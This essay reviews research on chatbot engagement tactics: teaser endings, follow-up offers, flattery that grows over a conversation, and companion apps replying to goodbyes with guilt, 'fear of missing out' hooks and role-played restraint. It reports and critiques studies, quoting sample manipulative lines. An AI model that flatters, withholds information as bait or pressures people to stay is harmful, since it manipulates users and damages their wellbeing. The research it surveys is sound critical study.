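The case for follow-up offers would be stronger if users enjoyed more back-and-forth. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *How Does Conversation Length Impact User's Satisfaction?*, using two GPT-4 chatbots on the workplace messaging app Slack. One answered at once, while the other first asked up to three, five or seven questions. Each of the 24 participants asked the chatbots six questions from a set that earlier raters had scored for how well each question suited a conversation. "Is it possible to make a good situation out of any bad situation?" scored high, and a request for a website showing a Marvel series scored low.

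For the questions that suited conversation, average satisfaction was 3.64 out of 5 when the chatbot answered immediately, 3.44 when it asked three questions first, 3.57 when it asked five, and 4.33 when it asked seven. The seven-question average came from only 12 conversations. For the other questions, the immediate answer scored highest, at 4.36, though the differences were small. Several participants said their preference depended on the question or on whether they were in a hurry.

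This was an early study of an older model, and the model asked its extra questions before answering, when the user still had a reason to reply. The study therefore offers little evidence about what people want after an answer. It does suggest that always asking questions will suit some requests and irritate people who make other kinds.

A larger experiment found that questions can please users without making them better off. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing earbuds or planning a trip to New York. Half answered two clarifying questions before seeing a recommendation. These participants felt better understood, were more satisfied and wrote fewer requests for changes, so here the extra turns at the start probably avoided some at the end. They also accepted 60% of the recommendations unchanged, compared with 46% in the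 group asked no questions.

Some of that difference is reasonable, because the recommendations matched the preferences people had just given. But the researchers had planted a mistake in two of every three recommendations, such as a two-week wait for a lock that the user needed within one week. People who had answered questions accepted 52% of these flawed recommendations, compared with 39% in the other group. They also spent less time reviewing each reply, an average of 55 seconds compared with 81. They were especially likely to miss mistakes about something the chatbot had asked about. Clarifying questions are still the most defensible kind of question, but this result is a reason not to treat satisfaction as proof that an exchange helped.

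### Whether people notice

Shi and colleagues group wordy answers and excessive follow-up questions under the category "interaction padding". To find out whether people recognise such behaviour as manipulative, they interviewed 34 regular chatbot users aged 18 to 29 over Zoom. Each participant read 11 scenarios with two possible replies in random order, one containing a dark pattern and one meant to be neutral. Without saying which was which, the interviewer asked whether anything felt manipulative or deceptive and which reply the participant preferred.

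Nineteen of the 34 participants (56%) recognised interaction padding, compared with 31 who recognised unrequested product recommendations. Only excessive flattery and the undisclosed use of other people's writing were recognised by fewer participants. Some took the long answer for thoroughness, and others were satisfied because the information they needed was somewhere in it. One participant who noticed the padding called it "pointless".

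In the padding scenario, a programmer who has set the assistant to be concise asks only what is wrong with a loop and says not to generate the full code. The padded reply explains the bug at length and ends, "Would you like me to rewrite the full function for you?" This is worse than an ordinary closing offer because the programmer has already said not to write the full code.

The 56% figure is therefore a poor guide to how people see closing offers in general. The reply was also too long, and frustrated participants complained about that. Several of the supposedly neutral replies in other scenarios also end with offers, including "Let me know if you'd like help setting that up on your device." The researchers evidently considered closing offers normal in those cases, and many users probably do too.

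Across all 11 scenarios, participants recognised the dark pattern in 310 of 374 comparisons (83%), and in 57 of those 310 they preferred the manipulative reply anyway. However, the researchers also report that the average participant recognised about 7.5 of the 11 patterns, which would come to only about 255 comparisons. The larger total may include people who saw the problem only after the interviewer explained it. The results are also limited because each pattern appeared in just one scenario and participants were judging replies to someone else's request. Someone in the middle of a task, with nobody asking about manipulation, would probably notice less.

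### Whether people accept, and whether they are glad

No published study appears to have measured both how often users accept follow-up offers and whether they are glad they did. The closest figures come from a study of whether assistants with long-term memory mistake their own suggestions for the user's instructions. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) searched 1,796 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection, for the assistant's proposals about what it would do next, and used language models to classify the user's response to each.

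| User's response | Share of 395 proposals |
|---|---|
| Accepted explicitly | 7.3% |
| Accepted with limits | 2.0% |
| Went along without saying yes | 41.3% |
| Changed the proposal | 21.5% |
| Rejected it | 3.5% |
| Did not take it up | 24.3% |

About half of the proposals led to some form of acceptance, and outright refusals were rare. These figures don't show how often users accept trailing offers, partly because a proposal in this study could come in the middle of a task, when the user still needed something. More importantly, Chen and colleagues counted only proposals that the user replied to, in conversations with at least three user messages, so the table leaves out anyone who got their answer, ignored the offer and closed the window.

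That omission could make the acceptance rate look much higher. Suppose 100 users see an offer, 60 leave without replying, 20 accept and 20 write about something else. Half of those who replied accepted the offer, but only a fifth of all users did.

Companies with full records could calculate the lower figure fairly easily. It is harder to find out whether users were glad they accepted an offer, because they can accept with one word and only learn afterwards how useful it was. A tenant who accepts an offer to write a firmer letter might send it the following week or never open it again, and the chat log would look the same in both cases.

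## Answers that hold something back

A chatbot's teaser describes the missing information only well enough to make it sound worth having, so a user who accepts it has little idea what they will get. A tenant who accepts a chatbot's offer to write a firmer letter to the landlord knows roughly what to expect.

The sponge-cake teaser does this in two short sentences. "There's one oven mistake" points to a gap in the user's knowledge, and "ruins most sponge cakes" implies that the missing information is valuable. By asking "Want to know what it is?", the chatbot then makes the user send another message to find out, though "yes" is enough.

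A magazine that advertises "the one mistake" on its cover already has the article inside, but a chatbot that offers to reveal one may not have an answer ready. A language model writes its replies piece by piece, so it can produce the teaser before it has generated any particular mistake. If the user says yes, the model then has to generate something that fits the description, and the result may be as minor as opening the oven door too early. The user has to send another message either way, but the word "withholding" can suggest more planning than there was.

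### A headache and a series of quicker cures

Lila Shroff, who wrote The Atlantic's report on chatbait, described asking a chatbot for headache tips. Each time a remedy failed, the chatbot offered another that would supposedly work faster. *All Talk and No Trousers*, a NextDraft newsletter item about her report, quotes her calling such offers at the end of a reply "prodding follow-up questions".

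The promise of speed makes these offers hard to ignore, since someone whose head still hurts after one remedy has good reason to want a quicker one. But if the chatbot knew of a quicker remedy, it should have suggested that first, and if it didn't, it had no basis for promising one. A doctor might also suggest a second treatment after the first fails, because the doctor learns something from the failure, whereas a gambler learns nothing from a near miss on a slot machine. A chatbot could offer a different remedy for the same reason, but that wouldn't justify saving the fastest for later.

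The later messages in such an exchange are not obviously excess turns, since the user still has a headache. The chatbot could have avoided most of them by listing several remedies at once, fastest first. Many headaches also fade by themselves within a few hours, so the user is likely to credit whichever remedy came last.

Shroff also clicked through the profiles of 20 AI characters on Instagram, and all of them messaged her first. Days later, she got a phone notification that one of them "wanted to chat". This was also an open loop, because she would have had to open the app to find out the topic.

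### Curiosity and unfinished tasks

Explanations of why open loops might work usually draw on three ideas from psychology. One is the information-gap account of curiosity, which the economist George Loewenstein proposed in 1994. He argued that curiosity is the unpleasant feeling people get when they notice a gap between what they know and what they want to know, so they need to know a little about a subject before they can be curious about it. He also expected curiosity to grow as the gap narrows, much as the last missing piece of a jigsaw bothers people more than the first. This fits the wording of many teasers. The phrase "one mistake" suggests to a keen baker that they need only one more fact to make a better cake.

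The other two ideas come from Berlin in the 1920s, where the psychologist Kurt Lewin argued that forming an intention creates a tension that lasts until the person carries it out. Bluma Zeigarnik gave people a series of small tasks, interrupted about half of them, and reported in 1927 that people remembered the interrupted tasks better, which is called the Zeigarnik effect. A year later, Maria Ovsiankina reported that people tended to return to interrupted tasks without being asked, which is called the Ovsiankina effect. Popular writing often confuses the effect on memory with the effect on behaviour.

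Only the second has held up well. In 2025, Ghibellini and Meier's *Interruption, recall and resumption* combined the results of 59 publications. Across the 38 that allowed the most common comparison, people recalled 0.99 interrupted tasks for every finished one, so interrupted tasks had no general memory advantage. A separate calculation showed a small advantage for them, but only eight publications, including Zeigarnik's own, could be used.

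Part of the original result came from the way Zeigarnik averaged her data. She calculated each person's ratio of interrupted to finished tasks recalled, then took the mean of those ratios. Suppose one person recalls eight interrupted tasks and four finished ones, and another recalls the reverse. Together they recall 12 of each, but their ratios are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25. This looks like a 25% advantage for interrupted tasks where none exists. Zeigarnik's own figure was 1.90, which falls to 1.61 if the task counts are averaged before dividing. That is still a large effect, but later researchers have not reliably reproduced it.

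Ghibellini and Meier's own figures fit poorly with their suggestion that Zeigarnik's participants were unusually absorbed in the tasks because they held professors in awe, and that modern participants are more distracted. When experimenters presented the tasks as a test of ability, which should have restored some of the old pressure, people recalled only 0.88 interrupted tasks for each finished one. They recalled 1.07 when conditions were deliberately relaxed.

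Some researchers, including Wendsche, Weigelt and Syrek (2026) in *Unfinished work tasks and work-related thoughts during off-job time*, also use Zeigarnik's name for a different claim, that people think about unfinished work in their free time. This is probably closer to what people mean when they say a cliffhanger "stays with you", and an experiment that asks people to list the tasks they did earlier doesn't test it.

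The evidence for the Ovsiankina effect is much better. Across 21 publications, people resumed interrupted tasks 67% of the time on average. In a recent online study of 875 people, researchers interrupted a puzzle game with a fake network problem and told players to wait 60 seconds. About 74% dismissed the message and went back to the game. Ghibellini and Meier compare the 67% average with a "chance rate" of 50%, but there is no reason to think people with nothing to finish would pick up a given task half the time. In some experiments, participants were alone in a room with little else to do. Others are more convincing because people went back to the task even when they had interesting alternatives.

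The effect applies less clearly to teasers. In these experiments, people were interrupted during a task they had already started. The baker who asked for an oven temperature has finished, and the sponge-cake teaser proposes a new task, so curiosity is the more plausible explanation there. The effect better fits the headache example, because the user set out to get rid of the headache and hasn't. It also better fits a companion app's request to hear how the user's day went, if the user had already begun telling the story.

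In the older experiments, people were less likely to resume a task if they had a close alternative or if the experimenter had promised to pay them for taking part. So a user who can find the oven mistake with a quick web search may feel little need to ask the chatbot, especially if they only wanted the temperature for work.

### A chatbot designed to leave something out

One experiment has tested this kind of ending directly, with the aim of helping users. In *Suggestive answers strategy in human-chatbot interaction*, Yamamoto (2024) worried that people accept chatbots' answers too readily. He reasoned that if an answer hinted at opinions without explaining them, users might ask about them and think harder. He took the idea from television cliffhangers and cited the Ovsiankina effect as the reason it might work.

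He recruited 300 people in Japan through a crowdsourcing site in August 2023 and analysed the results of 282. Each had to imagine that their city wanted their opinion on three policies, such as a carbon tax or charging for ambulances. They could ask a chatbot built on GPT-3.5 as many questions as they liked before writing down their view. Everyone began with the same request for an overview of the policy, and Yamamoto randomly assigned people to one of four versions of the chatbot:

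- The plain version simply gave the overview.
- The summary version added one sentence on why a certain kind of person might support the policy and one on why another might oppose it.
- The hint version mentioned that such people existed but not their reasons. It said only that some would be in favour "for one reason or another" and others against "for a certain reason".
- The version with links gave the same hints, and users could click to read each person's reasons. Those answers ended with more hints and more links.

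| Version | Average time per policy | Share of the main arguments that people mentioned | People who said they considered various perspectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 567 seconds | 42.1% | 34.9% |
| Summary | 532 seconds | 47.1% | 52.1% |
| Hint | 680 seconds | 47.0% | 62.8% |
| Hint with links | 574 seconds | Not reported | 62.7% |

People who saw the hint spent about a fifth longer on each policy than those who saw the plain version. They also asked more questions (4.27 compared with about 3.55) and wrote somewhat longer opinions. Because Yamamoto assigned people at random, this is good evidence that an answer with something missing can lengthen a conversation. One participant described the hint as a suggestion that he or she "should seek further clarification", and followed it.

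Whether it improved their thinking is less certain. Yamamoto concludes that the hint encouraged people to consider more perspectives and that the summary did not, but the two groups mentioned almost exactly the same share of the arguments. The hint version differed significantly from the plain version, while the summary version differed slightly more but not significantly. This can happen when results vary more within a group, and it doesn't show that the hint worked better than the summary. On this measure, telling people the reasons did as well as making them ask, and took about two and a half minutes less.

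One person with the summary version said that most of the information was "usable as-is". Yamamoto treats this as a problem because the chatbot seemed to have given enough information when it hadn't. He may be right about someone forming an opinion on public policy, but an answer they can use as it is would be ideal for someone with a headache.

The version with links made it easy to ask another question, and people using it asked the most, 4.96 per policy. They clicked links more often than they typed their own questions. Yet they finished nearly as quickly as people with the plain version, and their opinions did not cover significantly more arguments. Some participants clicked only the links that supported one side.

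The experiment still supports Yamamoto's broader point that leaving something out of an answer can help the user. Participants who saw hints were more likely to say they had looked at both sides. Good teachers also leave room for questions. Unlike a teaser added after a finished answer, his hint accurately described what was missing, pointed towards views the user might otherwise have ignored, and suited the task, because participants had agreed to spend time forming an opinion.

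The results may not carry over to today's chatbots, either. Nearly half the participants had never used a chatbot to look for information, and the hint in the basic version appeared only after the first answer. A hint at the end of every reply might make people more curious, or they might learn to skip it.

### The GPT-5.3 Instant episode

On 3 March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant, a new version of ChatGPT's most-used model, and promised fewer "unnecessary dead ends". In the announcement, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), the phrase appears to mean unnecessary refusals, though in hindsight it can sound like a plan to stop conversations from ending. In one example, a question about the path of an arrow over a very long distance, the previous model, GPT-5.2 Instant, began with a lengthy explanation of what it couldn't help with, while the new one went straight to the calculation.

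The announcement also shows that the teasers were not new. OpenAI printed answers from both models to a question about the biggest baseball signing of the winter. The older model ended by offering to explain whether the deal improves competitive balance "or quietly undermines it". The newer one offered to explain why the off-season "felt quieter than expected", which it called "an interesting signal" about the sport's future. OpenAI's comments on the two answers don't mention either ending, which suggests that whoever chose the examples saw nothing wrong with them.

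Users complained about the teasers, but in PCWorld's *ChatGPT quietly fixed its most annoying habit* (2026), a reviewer returning to ChatGPT after several months wrote with relief on 11 March that it had stopped asking follow-up questions. The two accounts may be compatible, since both baseball teasers are statements beginning "If you want", not questions.

On 16 March, OpenAI updated the model again. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the change improved the tone of follow-ups and reduced "teaser-style phrasing". The examples were "If you want…", "You'll never believe…" and "I can tell you these three things that…". The first can introduce an ordinary offer, but the other two are clearly teasers.

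OpenAI didn't say what had caused the teasers or how much the update reduced them. It may have trained the model to avoid dead ends, got teasers as a side effect, and removed them when users objected. The order of events fits that explanation but doesn't establish it. GPT-5.2 Instant was already writing teasers, and the dead ends seem to have been refusals. Ordinary training for approval is another possible explanation. The March release may have made teasers more common or merely more irritating. Finding out would require putting the same questions to both versions and counting the teasers, and OpenAI published no such figures.

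The episode is also weak evidence of intent. On 5 March, between the release and the fix, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4 Thinking, a model for more complex work, and advertised that it needed "less back and forth". A company trying to add turns in every product would be unlikely to advertise this, though it could still want longer conversations in some products than in others.

When GPT-5.5 Instant became the default model on 5 May, OpenAI said that it "asks fewer unnecessary follow-up questions", which implies that the previous model still asked some. The release notes from then until 30 October do not mention teasers again. This is only weak evidence that teasers did not return, since companies use release notes to announce improvements and are unlikely to list a relapse.

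Two features from October 2026 differ in whether they encourage the user to send another message. Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, now shows some users a suggested next message already written in the text box, much like Yamamoto's links. In ChatGPT, GPT-6 can start answering while it is still working and then add further findings "without another prompt". If it uses this ability to add the kind of extra fact that once appeared in a teaser, the user can read it without asking.

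## Praise and enthusiasm that rise as a conversation goes on

A chatbot that answers every question fully can still give someone a reason to keep talking by sounding more and more impressed with them. Suppose a woman who makes chutney asks a chatbot whether she could sell it at her local market. The chatbot calls this a nice idea and warns that the market may already have several chutney stalls. She mentions a possible name, and the chatbot says it's great. When she adds that she might put ginger in the next batch, it says she has a real instinct for flavour. Two messages later, after she asks about jar sizes, it tells her that she is building a brand people will talk about. Since the chatbot's first, more cautious reply, she has only mentioned a name and an ingredient and asked about jar sizes.

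### Warmth, rising enthusiasm and sycophancy

Rising enthusiasm differs from constant warmth, and readers can detect it only by comparing replies. A chatbot that says "nice idea" in its first reply and again in its tenth is warm throughout, but its enthusiasm has not risen. Even a rather cool chatbot can show rising enthusiasm, by starting with "that should work" and ending with "excellent plan". An update like the one that made ChatGPT more sycophantic in April 2025 could increase the praise in every reply without making it grow during a conversation.

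Sycophancy depends on whether the praise or agreement is justified. The chatbot would be sycophantic if it dropped its warning about rival stalls because the woman seemed happy, even if its tone stayed flat. Enthusiasm can also rise without sycophancy, because a third draft of the label that finally lists the allergens deserves more praise than the first.

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) scores sycophancy separately from appropriate warmth. In its main example, a team lead is frustrated with a colleague who missed a deadline and suspects that the delay was deliberate. A good reply acknowledges the frustration but points out that a missed deadline proves nothing about intent. A reply can fail by agreeing with the accusation, or by correcting the user while ignoring the frustration.

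The researchers tested eight models on 500 scenarios. One language model played the user for five messages, and another graded the conversation. Under pressure, the models tended to give in, or to turn cold when instructed to put accuracy first. The failure rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because the researchers favoured scenarios that another model had already failed. The results still suggest that a colder chatbot isn't necessarily an improvement. The study can't show whether praise grew during a conversation, because the grader gave each whole conversation one score for sycophancy and one for warmth.

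### How praise can feed on itself

A language model writes each reply by taking the conversation so far as its input and continuing it. By the fourth reply about the chutney, that input includes "great name" and "a real instinct for flavour". A speaker who has been gushing is likely to keep gushing, so the model's earlier praise makes more praise likely. The user's replies can have the same effect. If the woman writes "Aw, you've made my day!", a sober remark about stall fees becomes a less natural continuation. She may also share more of her hopes, which gives the chatbot more to praise.

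This is a better explanation of why praise persists than of why it grows. If each reply only matched the last, enthusiasm would stay level. For it to rise, each reply has to go a little further, perhaps because repeating "great name" would sound odd, or because the user's delight is slightly stronger than the compliment that prompted it. Enthusiasm can also fade through the same process, since a user who answers "ok" and asks about lids gives the chatbot little to build on.

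*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest evidence from real conversations, although it studied delusions rather than praise. The researchers obtained 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced delusional episodes while using chatbots. A language model labelled whether each message endorsed a delusion. The researchers then fitted a statistical model in which each message endorsing a delusion makes later ones more likely, with an effect that fades over time. They estimated how strongly users and chatbots influenced each other's messages and their own later ones.

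A user's delusional message had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot, but the effect halved in about half a turn. The chatbot's effect on its own later messages was weaker at first but took about two and a half turns to halve, so the effects of successive messages could add up. On these estimates, if a chatbot endorsed a delusion in every message, the combined effect on its next message would level off at about four times the effect of one message. If a user expressed a delusion in every message, the combined effect on the chatbot would level off at only about 1.3 times the effect of one message. On average, the chatbot's own earlier messages had the largest influence of all, roughly tripling the odds that it would endorse a delusion again.

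Praise may build up in the same way, but a conversation that stays on one topic would produce a similar pattern. If a user and a chatbot spend fifty messages on faster-than-light travel, the chatbot's messages will resemble one another whether or not the earlier ones influence the later ones. Mehta and colleagues couldn't settle this with an experiment, because encouraging delusions in people would be unethical. The equivalent experiment with praise would be harmless. Researchers could delete the compliments from a chatbot's earlier replies and see whether its next reply was less enthusiastic.

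### Whether flattery rises in every model

An attractor state is a pattern that conversations tend to settle into, whatever their topic. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, looked for such patterns by having language models debate each other for 20 turns on 20 controversial topics, with one model arguing for and the other against. Models debated either copies of themselves or different models. A language model acting as a judge then scored each message, counting praise of the other debater or of the conversation itself as flattery.

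| Model | Flattery, turns 1–3 | Flattery, turns 18–20 | Positive tone, turns 1–3 | Positive tone, turns 18–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Nemotron | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.19 |

Flattery rose in three of these models and fell in the other three, although all six started at similar levels. Whether a long conversation makes a model more flattering therefore seems to depend on the model. Positive tone changed more consistently, rising in five of the six. Claude Haiku became more positive while flattering less, so a cheerful tone is a poor measure of flattery.

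A debate about school uniforms between GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash Lite began with mild appreciation of a "really thoughtful counterpoint". By the later turns, the models had almost stopped arguing and were calling each other's dedication and commitment inspiring. When Claude Haiku debated itself about New Year's resolutions, one copy eventually wrote, "I need to gently interrupt this pattern".

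Models also flattered more when they debated Gemini Flash Lite, Qwen 3.5 or GPT-4o mini than when they debated themselves, and slightly less when they debated Claude Haiku or Grok 4.1. Because the researchers chose the pairings, this is fairly good evidence that one speaker's manner affects how much the other flatters. It supports the part of the feedback path in which a user's pleased replies lead the chatbot to flatter more.

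However, a model in one of these debates always sends another long, polite message, whereas a person might type "thanks" and leave. The debates also used mostly small models, and newer ones may drift differently.

Tests that simulate a user's side of the conversation mostly measure whether a model gives in to pressure. *SPINE* (2026) continues for up to 25 turns and adapts each challenge to the model's previous reply. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) compares replies to medical questions and finds that 6.99% were sycophantic in conversations of several turns, compared with 2.53% in single exchanges. The rate was higher in four of the five models. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) reports an exception among models that work with images as well as text. Sycophancy in the reasoning of Grok-4.2-Reasoning fell from 37.13% in single exchanges to 10.85% over several turns. These results are only indirectly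 relevant to praise, because a model that repeatedly refuses to endorse a false medical claim might still praise a cheerful user's cooking too highly.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) comes closer, because it rates flattery separately from agreement, both for whole conversations and for first replies. But a rating of a whole conversation doesn't show when the flattery increased. *EmoHarbor* (2026) follows conversations turn by turn, using simulated users who want emotional support. As conversations with the Chinese model Doubao-Pro went on, all its scores fell slightly and its replies became noticeably more repetitive. The scores measured the quality of support, not enthusiasm, but the results suggest that sympathetic replies can become stale as well as more intense. To measure enthusiasm itself, researchers would need to score every reply in conversations with real people.

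### Praise in very long conversations

Even if praise does rise, it may not keep people talking. The largest study of real logs that bears on this is *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026). The study covers 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 users who had reported psychological harm. The researchers collected the logs through a survey and a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and Mehta and colleagues used much the same logs. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o, which then powered ChatGPT.

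The researchers drew up 28 labels for things that users and chatbots said, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to be sentient. They then used a Gemini model to apply the labels to every message. About 65% of the chatbots' messages were labelled as containing praise or encouragement. About 37% were labelled as claiming that the user or their ideas had grand significance. In one example, a chatbot said an idea was the kind of thing that "becomes multi-billion-dollar IP". Another message used praise to support a trailing offer, asking whether to explore a user's idea further "because honestly, it's a huge potential angle".

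These percentages show how common praise was, but not whether it increased. The figure for grand significance is doubtful. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, they agreed with that label on only 4 of the 13 messages Gemini had given it to, compared with 15 of 18 for ordinary praise.

After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After the chatbot claimed to be sentient, it was more than 50% longer. Claims of grand significance, the closest of these to inflated praise, were also associated with longer conversations, as were claims to abilities the chatbot lacked.

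Moore and colleagues conclude that relational themes "promoted extremely long conversations". Their method can't show this, as they partly acknowledge when they describe their results as correlations. They compared messages at the same relative point in different conversations. At the halfway point, a conversation of 1,000 messages has 500 left, while one of 20 has 10. A code that is more common in long conversations will therefore seem to predict a long remainder, even if those conversations would have lasted just as long without it.

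Chatbots might express romantic interest more often in longer conversations because somebody who has fallen in love with a chatbot will probably talk to it for longer whatever it says, and acting out a romance takes more messages than asking for career advice. The user could also make the first move. Chatbots were far more likely to express romantic interest in the three messages after a user had done so.

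*SENSE-7* (2025) provides a parallel from 695 conversations in which participants rated the empathy of a chatbot's replies turn by turn. Conversations with at least one poor rating averaged 11.7 turns, compared with 9.5 for the rest. A longer conversation has more chances to include a poor rating, so this difference doesn't show that bad replies keep users talking.

The sample is also a problem, because Moore and colleagues left out logs that showed no sign of delusions, and one person supplied 31% of the messages. People who received the same extravagant praise but dismissed it and left are therefore missing. The study is good evidence that inflated praise accompanies some very long and harmful conversations, but it can't be used to estimate how much praise lengthens an ordinary one.

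### Flattery that users see through

Interviews can show how flattery feels to the person receiving it. For *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), Vecchione, Ye and colleagues interviewed 18 US adults who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support at least once a week. Eight also kept diaries for four weeks.

Participants called the flattery "glazing", and many had written instructions against it into their chatbot's settings. One said that whatever she told the chatbot, "it was going to validate me and tell me I was right". Another wished that hers "would fight with me a little bit more". Both were complaining about constant approval rather than approval that grew.

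These users often knew that a compliment was empty, whereas a gambler may mistake a disguised loss for a win. But knowing didn't always remove the compliment's appeal. The woman who complained of constant validation said she could easily have been drawn in if she hadn't been "in a better spot".

People mostly said they carried on because therapy was too expensive, friends were busy, or they didn't want to burden anyone, reasons that have little to do with compliments. These users may put up with flattery to get help they can't find elsewhere. One man described his use as an addiction and noticed "a little bit of withdrawal" after cutting back, but he found it addictive because the chatbot didn't judge him and talked through his emotions, which is closer to steady acceptance than to rising praise.

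Vecchione and colleagues argue that validation is the mechanism that sustains engagement. That is plausible, but 18 interviews can't establish it, particularly since the study recruited only people who already used chatbots every week, so it would have missed anyone the flattery had driven away.

### When encouragement helps

Some of this encouragement is worth having. Participants in the same study valued a listener who was immediately available and helped them put their feelings into words. In *EmoHarbor*, the models that gave better support had longer conversations, mainly because the simulated users left when the support failed. Real users may be more patient, or may leave because they feel better, but the result is a reminder that people sometimes stay because a conversation is helping.

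Encouragement could also help people finish something difficult. Selling chutney involves tedious food-safety forms, and a chatbot that acknowledges the woman's progress might help her complete them when she would otherwise give up. Its enthusiasm could reasonably rise as she gets closer to finishing. This effect is plausible, since a good teacher's encouragement can have it, but none of these studies tested it with chatbots.

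But persisting with a task is different from persisting with a conversation about it. Hearing "Two forms done, and the last one is short" encourages her to return to the paperwork, while "You're building a brand people will talk about" mostly gives her a pleasant reason to keep typing. If the second remark also makes her forget the warning about other chutney stalls, she may not remember it until her first morning at the market.

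## What chatbots say when a user tries to leave

A chat log usually doesn't make clear whether the user was ready to stop. A goodbye makes that fairly clear, so a reply that tries to keep the user talking is easier to judge than a compliment or an offer of more help. Most of the evidence on such replies comes from *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, Zeliha Oğuz-Uğuralp and Ahmet Kaan-Uğuralp. They recorded how companion apps respond to a goodbye, then tested similar responses on people to see who stayed in the conversation.

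According to the Harvard Gazette's *'I exist solely for you, remember?'* (2025), researchers found that between 11% and 20% of users said goodbye before leaving, depending on the data, though on some apps more than half did after longer conversations. De Freitas points out that a goodbye signals that the user is about to leave, which can tempt companies that make money from engagement to intervene at that moment.

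### Six ways to answer a goodbye

The researchers audited six apps. On five of them (PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI and Chai), people talk to companions or invented characters. The sixth, Flourish, focuses on mental health and wellbeing. A GPT model played the user, exchanged four messages with the chatbot and then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now." The researchers repeated this 200 times per app, for a total of 1,200 replies. They sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics.

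| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative answers |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% |
| Claiming to be hurt | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21.1% |
| Pressing for a reply | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 19.8% |
| Fear of missing out | "I took a selfie today … Do you want to see it?" | 15.5% |
| Restraint | The character grabs the user's arm and says, "No, you're not going." | 13.4% |
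| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on as before | 3.2% |

The shares add up to 107%, presumably because some answers used more than one tactic.

PolyBuzz gave manipulative answers to 59% of goodbyes, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.AI to 26.5%, Chai to 13.5% and Flourish to none. The overall figure of 37.4% excludes Flourish, and including it would lower the figure to 31%.

Some press reports, including Tangermann's *Harvard Research Uncovers the Emotional Tactics Behind AI Chatbots*, give 43% instead, probably from an earlier draft of the paper. In the latest version, the researchers report 37.4% in their results but still refer to "nearly half" of answers in their closing discussion, which looks left over from that draft. PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika and Character.AI alone average 43%, though that may be a coincidence.

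### What people did after the goodbye

To test whether these answers work, the researchers ran an experiment with 1,161 people and registered their analysis plan in advance. Each person chatted for 15 minutes with a GPT-4-based companion called Jessie and then had to send a goodbye. The researchers had randomly assigned each person to a group, which determined Jessie's answer. After reading it, people could press a button to end the conversation or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

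The comparison group received "Goodbye and take care. I hope you have a calm and peaceful day". The other groups received lines from the audit, covering every tactic except ignoring the goodbye.

| Jessie's answer | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent | Words written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | 16 | 0.23 | 2.5 |
| Claiming to be hurt | 42 | 0.93 | 9.9 |
| Leaving too soon | 43 | 0.98 | 10.5 |
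| Pressing for a reply | 55 | 1.46 | 13.8 |
| Restraint | 63 | 1.59 | 16.1 |
| Fear of missing out | 98 | 3.60 | 17.4 |

All five tactics beat the ordinary goodbye on all three measures. The most effective line was a teaser, "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing."

The widely quoted claim that manipulative goodbyes raise engagement up to 14-fold comes from the teaser. Users who saw it sent an average of 3.60 further messages, nearly 16 times the comparison group's 0.23, so the researchers seem to have counted only the increase. The multiple is so large because at least three-quarters of the comparison group wrote nothing more. The teaser added between three and four messages of about five words each, and kept users in the conversation 82 seconds longer.

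Participants were assigned at random, so the answers almost certainly caused these differences. It is less clear that manipulation did, because the ordinary goodbye closes the conversation while the other answers invite a response. No group received a harmless question such as "Any plans for the evening?", which might also have kept some people typing. Participants also said goodbye because the software told them to, so they may have been in less of a hurry than people who actually need to leave.

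In a second experiment, 1,160 people chatted for 5 or 15 minutes and then got either the teaser or the ordinary goodbye. The teaser worked about equally well after both lengths of chat, so its effect doesn't seem to depend on people getting to know the chatbot first.

### Curiosity, anger and politeness

After the first experiment, participants rated how curious, angry, guilty or entertained they had felt on reading Jessie's answer. Curiosity statistically explained part of the teaser's effect on how long people stayed, how many messages they sent and how many words they wrote. Anger helped explain why people wrote more after each of the five tactics, but not why they stayed longer, which is consistent with short, irritated replies. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the effect.

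People gave these ratings after they had finished chatting, so some who had stayed may have decided afterwards that they must have been curious. The second experiment has the same weakness, but its averages are easier to interpret. Among people who had chatted for 15 minutes, the teaser raised curiosity but not expected enjoyment. Curiosity averaged 68 out of 100 after the teaser and 52 after the ordinary goodbye. Ratings of whether it had seemed fun or pleasant to continue averaged 57 after the teaser and 58 after the ordinary goodbye.

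The researchers also read 250 conversations in which someone had replied to a manipulative answer. Everyone who replied to the teaser showed curiosity, often with something like "Sure what is it?" Across all five tactics, though, 75% of people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. One person told the chatbot that had pretended to grab their arm, "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST". Another replied to a needy message with "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

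Much of the added engagement therefore came from people who were still trying to leave. A company that measures engagement by counting messages would count a second goodbye as more engagement.

### What it costs the company

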